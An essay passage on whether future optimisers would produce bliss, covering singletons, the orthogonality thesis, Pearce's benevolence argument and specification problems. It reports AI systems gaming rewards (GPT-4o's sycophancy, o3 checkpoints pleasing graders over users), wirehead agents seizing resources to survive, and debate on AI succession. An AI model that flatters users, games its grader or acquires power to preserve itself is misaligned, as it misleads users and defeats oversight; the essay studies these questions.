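Bostrom acknowledges that the search for a singleton could end in a permanent, oppressive global regime. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a regime might last. Past tyrannies had freer and richer neighbours, whose example showed that people could live differently and whose growth put pressure on the tyrants. A world tyranny would have no such neighbours, so it could stagnate without falling behind, and avoiding all change would make it easier for the rulers to stay in power.

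Even a well-meaning singleton might decay. Robin Hanson has argued that organisms, legal systems, software and firms all tend to "rot" with age. When a firm becomes slow and confused, a younger one can take its customers. A world government would have no rival to replace it, so its mistakes might accumulate for as long as it lasted. On this view, suppressing competition could be more dangerous than allowing it, because competition removes institutions that no longer work. But a rival that replaces a decaying government may be better at governing without caring any more about happiness, so the argument supports keeping some competition more strongly than it supports letting competition decide everything.

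If there are locusts elsewhere in the universe, a civilisation that has suppressed competition at home may also be too weak to resist them. Carlsmith accepts this, though he guesses that life is too rare for us ever to meet any.

Suppose a singleton has a 30 per cent chance of producing all the happiness it can, a 60 per cent chance of producing none, and a 10 per cent chance of producing an equally large amount of suffering. On average, it achieves 20 per cent of what is possible (30 − 10). In our growth example, hedonic agents who devoted 5 per cent of their growth to bliss ended up with 60 per cent of the stars, while those who devoted 10 per cent ended up with 2 per cent. If all those stars then went to bliss and their rivals felt nothing, the first group would do better without the singleton and the second would do better with it. Hedonists are therefore less likely to need a singleton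 if they postpone bliss in favour of growth.

These figures depend on hedonism being true. If friendship or knowledge also matters for its own sake, a singleton that perfectly carried out a plan to make hedonium forever could waste most of the future. Uncontrolled competition might waste it too, but a singleton could also prevent anyone from correcting the mistake. Hedonists who are unsure of their view therefore have a reason to want a singleton that protects happy minds without deciding how every galaxy is used.

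Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a lot of control over locust-like values, despite the risks. An audience member suggested banning only locusts, and Carlsmith agreed that this would make the problem easier if few other values had an unfair advantage. But someone would still have to recognise locusts before they became powerful. He compares the danger to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children after hearing that they would overthrow him.

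The control might not have to last for ever. If defence beats attack, an authority could inspect every probe before launch to prevent locusts from leaving, then hand over most of its power once other groups had claimed the reachable stars. If attack beats defence, the inspections could never stop, because a single group that turned locust later could threaten all the others.

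## Would a powerful optimiser arrive at bliss by itself?

Hedonists would have less need of treaties and inspections if the most powerful minds of the future would choose bliss anyway. A machine far more intelligent than people might come to care about pleasure because it understood what pleasure and pain are like. It might also produce bliss because someone told it to make people happy, or reach bliss by accident when it took control of its own reward.

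### Understanding pain

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), Pearce argues that a mind that deserved to be called superintelligent would be benevolent. He complains that IQ tests measure only skill with rules and patterns, and that most people imagine advanced AI as having more of that skill. A "full-spectrum superintelligence", as he calls it, would also know how every possible experience feels, including a bat's. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), he describes this combination as "Turing plus Shulgin", after the computer scientist Alan Turing and Alexander Shulgin, a chemist who invented many psychedelic drugs and tried them on himself.

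Pearce assumes that experiences are as real a part of the world as electrons, so a mind that couldn't know what agony is like would be ignorant of something basic and wouldn't be superintelligent. He claims that nobody can represent agony accurately without grasping that it matters. If your hand is in a fire, you pull it out without asking whether you ought to, because the sense that you ought not to be in this state is part of the pain. Natural selection gave each of us the illusion that our own point of view is special, because it helped our ancestors to breed, and he thinks a superintelligence would see through it. It would therefore respond to anyone's agony as you respond to your burning hand, and Pearce suggests that it might do this for every suffering creature it could reach.

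His human example is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else touched or hurt feel it on their own bodies. He thinks it makes deliberate unkindness practically impossible, but the evidence is mixed. In a study by Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward (2007), ten people with the condition scored higher than others on the emotional reactions part of an empathy questionnaire, but not on the social skills part. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues (2016) studied a larger group and did not find that they had more empathy than others.

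Even if Pearce is right, the superintelligence he describes might not be good for humans. He doubts that it would want us "omnivorous killer apes" to go on living as we are, and suggests it might turn our matter into blissful angels. He also isn't sure that it would make hedonium. A few planet-sized minds with sublime experiences might be better than the largest possible quantity of tiny pleasures, and he regards the best arrangement as an open question.

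### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the opposite view, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that in principle more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. For example, a brilliant machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

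Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted above all to be less intelligent wouldn't stay highly intelligent for long, and no agent could use a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down. He sets such goals aside and asks what someone who denies the thesis has to believe about a goal like making paperclips whatever pain it causes. If no highly intelligent agent could have that goal, then a whole society with vast resources couldn't design one that did in a million years, even if a powerful being threatened to destroy everyone for failing. No training or evolution could produce one either. And the society couldn't pursue the goal effectively itself, however strong its motives, which is very hard to believe of human beings. Armstrong admits that this doesn't prove we could build such an agent.

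Pearce can accept most of this. He agrees that a machine without feelings could turn the world into hedonium or dolorium without knowing the difference, and he thinks digital computers will probably never feel anything. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them, or have other desires strong enough to override them. So they disagree partly about which minds to call superintelligent. Bostrom's definition is more useful for predicting the future, because a machine that felt nothing could still take over a galaxy. A commenter who defended Pearce's argument conceded this point after the blog Qualia Computing reprinted part of his essay as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019).

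### From knowing a feeling to acting on it

In the same comments, Gordon Worley objected that Pearce assumes a superintelligence would understand others as humans do, by reusing the machinery it uses to understand itself. It might instead predict our behaviour from the outside, as a doctor can predict the course of a fever without catching it. Even if such a machine were missing something, as Pearce would say, it could still know enough to get whatever it wanted from us.

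Suppose the machine does feel exactly what we feel. Your agony gives you a motive to end it, so a machine with a copy of your agony would have a motive to end the copy. It could do that by helping you or by ceasing to pay attention to you. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1981) found both reactions in students who watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks and could volunteer to take her place. Among students who had read that Elaine was unlike them, 64 per cent volunteered if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18 per cent did if they were free to leave. Among those who had read that she was like them, most volunteered either way. All of them saw the same distress, so seeing it didn't by itself determine what they did. There were only 44 students, though, and Pearce could fairly reply that none of them felt the shocks as Elaine would have.

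Bostrom takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that avoids that reply. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future experiences normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes he suffers as anyone would, so he knows what he is choosing. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. But he may be excellent at planning, and his indifference doesn't seem to come from ignorance of how agony feels.

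Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Pearce in an online argument. He said that a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could know exactly why we find pain so compelling without caring about it, as a novelist can understand a murderer he has invented without wanting to kill anyone. Pearce found this hard to accept. He said that two superintelligences with perfect knowledge of each other's feelings could no more disagree than two mirror-touch synaesthetes, who feel the touch they see others receive, could have a fist fight.

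The weak point in his argument is the step from "this pain is as real as mine" to "I should act on it as if it were mine". A mind that sees no point of view as special could conclude that it has no reason to give its own pain priority, but it could then care about everyone's pain or about nobody's. As Carlsmith's nihilist showed, someone can agree that pain feels bad and still deny that there is any reason to end it. Knowing how pain feels may well make concern more likely in minds built like ours, but it doesn't guarantee concern in other kinds of mind.

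### Would reflection lead everyone to the same place?

A mind that wasn't moved at once might still reason its way to the right values. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that most people with power probably wouldn't come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, even if they had superintelligent advisers and plenty of time to think.

If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to obey them. People who expected a moral truth to change their motives might prefer not to learn it. If there are no such truths, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to end up agreeing. Their values may seem similar now only because they have reflected so little. Two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still near each other after ten metres, but they may be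 very far apart after 100 miles.

To want the same future, even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on exactly what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best out of a huge number that nobody has ever had. Forethought sees no reason to expect this much agreement if there are no objective truths about value. If that is right, two machines could each reflect perfectly, decide to fill the universe with bliss, and still regard the universe the other would create as mostly wasted.

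Self-interest might lead to bliss even if moral reflection doesn't. Pearce thinks that most sentient beings seek happiness much of the time, so more intelligent ones should get better at finding it. He points out that seeking happiness doesn't make anyone a utilitarian, since Genghis Khan wasn't trying to make everyone happy. Forethought describes conditions under which selfish people might do nearly as well as utilitarians. If anyone who feels pleasure can tell from the experience that it is good, and the best future is the one with the most well-being, people seeking the best life for themselves might all discover the same wonderful experiences.

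Selfish people would probably be very happy themselves, but the total happiness could still be a tiny fraction of what a classical utilitarian would want from the same resources. The best experiences might belong to minds so alien that none of us could have them and remain ourselves, just as a bat couldn't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Selfish people would also have no reason to create happy minds that were of no use to them, and they might create miserable servants if that suited them.

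### Telling a machine to make people happy

In *Super-Intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed giving machines the right goal from the start. Designers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned ability into much more powerful machines, as the feeling that governed all their behaviour. The powerful machines would learn to do whatever made people happy.

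Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, objected that a network trained to distinguish smiles from frowns might respond just as strongly to a tiny picture of a smile. A superintelligence that used this network as its goal might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was better than any human and wouldn't be fooled by tiny pictures.

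Yudkowsky answered that the machine could know that a picture isn't a person and still value the picture. In every training example, a happy person and a smiling shape appear together, so a machine that values either one gets the same score. The difference shows only when the machine can create its own examples. A human body uses roughly ten million joules a day, while arranging a few thousand atoms into a smile might take less than a billionth of a joule. A machine that valued the shape would therefore make pictures and not need people. A hedonist would find the result worthless, since pictures feel nothing.

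Richard Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, dismisses this whole class of stories as logically incoherent. The nanny is a machine ordered to make people happy, which forces them all onto dopamine drips despite their protests. To behave like this, it would have to know that its plan contradicted almost everything people had ever told it about happiness, and that its reasoning could be mistaken, yet act as if it couldn't be. Loosemore thinks a machine with such a flaw would quickly notice it.

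Rob Bensinger had already answered a similar argument of Loosemore's in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), pointing out that a machine can understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. Which of them is right depends on that goal. Loosemore's reply works if the goal is to do what people mean by "make us happy", because their protests are then strong evidence that the machine has gone wrong. But if the goal is to raise a fixed measure of dopamine, the protests aren't evidence about dopamine, and the machine has no reason to stop.

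Some of this dispute looks out of date now that the leading AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing. They can easily tell a contented person from a drawing of a smile, and they will not suggest a dopamine drip when asked to make somebody happy. Hibbard was right that machines could learn to recognise happiness well, and Loosemore that a capable system could interpret an instruction in the light of everything else people say. But developers then adjust these systems with rewards, often based on what people approve of, and Yudkowsky's problem can return. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had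 kept flattery in check. The thumbs-up had much the same role as Hibbard's smile, and the model flattered users despite its excellent understanding of language.

Most people who ask for happiness want it together with their friends, their freedom and some contact with reality, so a machine that understood their instructions better would give them roughly that rather than pleasure alone. It would make hedonium only if it served a convinced hedonist, or if it took the word "happiness" more literally than most people do.

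### Seizing the reward

A machine might also artificially stimulate itself rather than us. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) studied idealised agents with access to a "delusion box", which let them change anything they perceived. They argued that an agent built to seek reward would use the box to give itself the maximum reward at every step. Agents built to reach a goal or to make correct predictions would also use it to deceive themselves. Only an agent built to seek knowledge would leave the box alone, because it can't learn anything from observations it has made up.

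Hibbard (2012) replied in *Model-Based Utility Functions* that designers could avoid the problem. The agent would use its observations to build a model of the world, then judge outcomes by the state of the world in that model. If its goal was for people to be healthy, it would gain nothing from a false picture of healthy people.

An agent that did use the box could still be dangerous. Pearce thinks that wireheads threaten nobody because, like junkies, they have no urge to make everyone else like them. But Ring and Orseau found that once an agent can have all the reward it wants, it behaves as if its only aim were to survive. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 at each step for as long as it exists. With a one-in-1,000 chance of destruction at each step, it can expect a total reward of about 1,000. If it cut that risk to one in 10,000, it could expect about 10,000. It might therefore seize a great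 deal of energy and matter to defend itself, including some that hedonists would have used for happy minds.

Hedonists might not mind if the agent were ecstatic, but its reward is only a number. If that number were pleasure, a programmer could turn a miserable agent into a blissful one by adding 100 to each reward, even where, as with the hand on the stove, the change made no difference to what the agent did. It would be strange if pleasure worked that way. Even in animals, wanting a reward is partly separate from enjoying it. A machine might want its reward without enjoying it, or it might do both, but we couldn't tell which from the size of the reward.

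The comparison with a drug addict is even weaker for language models trained in the usual way. Developers calculate rewards during training and use them to adjust the model, but when people use the finished model, there is normally no reward for it to seize. Training can, however, leave the model with a tendency to do whatever it predicts would have earned a reward.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that had included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and observed its behaviour. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often, so reinforcement learning can teach a model to please whatever hands out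 its rewards. The experiment didn't test whether pleasing the grader feels like anything to the model, which is all that would make such success valuable to a hedonist.

### Would humans do any better?

An AI that didn't care about bliss would disappoint a classical utilitarian, but humans might too. In posts on the EA Forum, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that utilitarians have no clear reason to expect humans to produce more value than AI systems would, even if those systems didn't share our goals. Few people are utilitarians, and most spend nearly everything they have on themselves and their families. AI systems sophisticated enough to run a civilisation might well be conscious, and might create a great many satisfied minds while pursuing their own goals. They would also have learned from human writing, so they might share some of our values.

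Some figures in Forethought's essay support his low estimate of human generosity. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which could earn them $800 billion a year without reducing their capital. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of those potential earnings. Very little of what they give goes towards increasing total happiness in the universe.

People can certainly feel pleasure, and AI systems may not be able to. This is a reason to prefer human control, but it is weaker than it seems, because a civilisation under human control would probably also use AI systems for most of its work and might contain far more of them than people. If AI systems can't feel anything, most of the minds in either future would feel nothing, and the human future would be better only by whatever pleasure its people felt or deliberately created.

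The total amount of pleasure depends more on whether anyone sets out to create it than on how happy the average mind is. Forethought compares someone who loves owning books with someone who finds them useful, and expects the first to end up with far more. Similarly, AI systems that made happy minds only because happy minds worked well would make fewer of them than a hedonist would. Suppose again that hedonium yields a million times as much pleasure per joule as an ordinary happy mind, and that people give it a thousandth of their energy and use the rest for ordinary happy lives. If one unit is what all the energy would yield in ordinary happy lives, they produce about 1,001 units. With the same energy, AI systems that made no hedonium but ran minds twice as happy as ours would produce 2. If one in 500 of those systems were a hedonist with an equal share of the energy, the AI systems together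 would produce about 2,002 units, twice as many as the people.

Barnett's critics therefore need a reason to think that a commitment to hedonism, or to whatever values are correct, would be more common among humans than among AI systems. They can point out that every human utilitarian came to that view from human feelings and upbringing, which other people share, while training might give AI systems different motives, such as the wish to please a grader. But if Forethought is right that people with different starting points will not agree even after long reflection, the human advantage may be small, though nobody has good evidence of its size.

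The number of independent decision-makers also matters. Forethought hopes for trade between moral views, which can work only if someone with resources to trade holds the right view. Eight billion people hold many views, but if copies of a single AI took over, there might be only one view left. If that view was wrong, there would be nobody to bargain with. A world of many different AI systems would avoid this problem.

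People who aren't hedonists often care who is in charge. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts two views. On the "humanity forever" view, great futures have recognisably human values. On the other, which the thread associates with Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor", great futures must be radically different from humanity today. A hedonist has no basic reason to side with either, since pleasure is equally good whoever feels it and whoever brings it about. Most of us would still find a violent takeover unacceptable, because we give special weight to the people now alive whom it would harm.

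Someone who thought the two prospects equally good would still have a reason to keep humans in control for now. People could hand power to AI systems later, once they knew more about what those systems valued and whether they felt anything. If people handed it over now and then discovered that the systems felt nothing, they might have no way to take it back.
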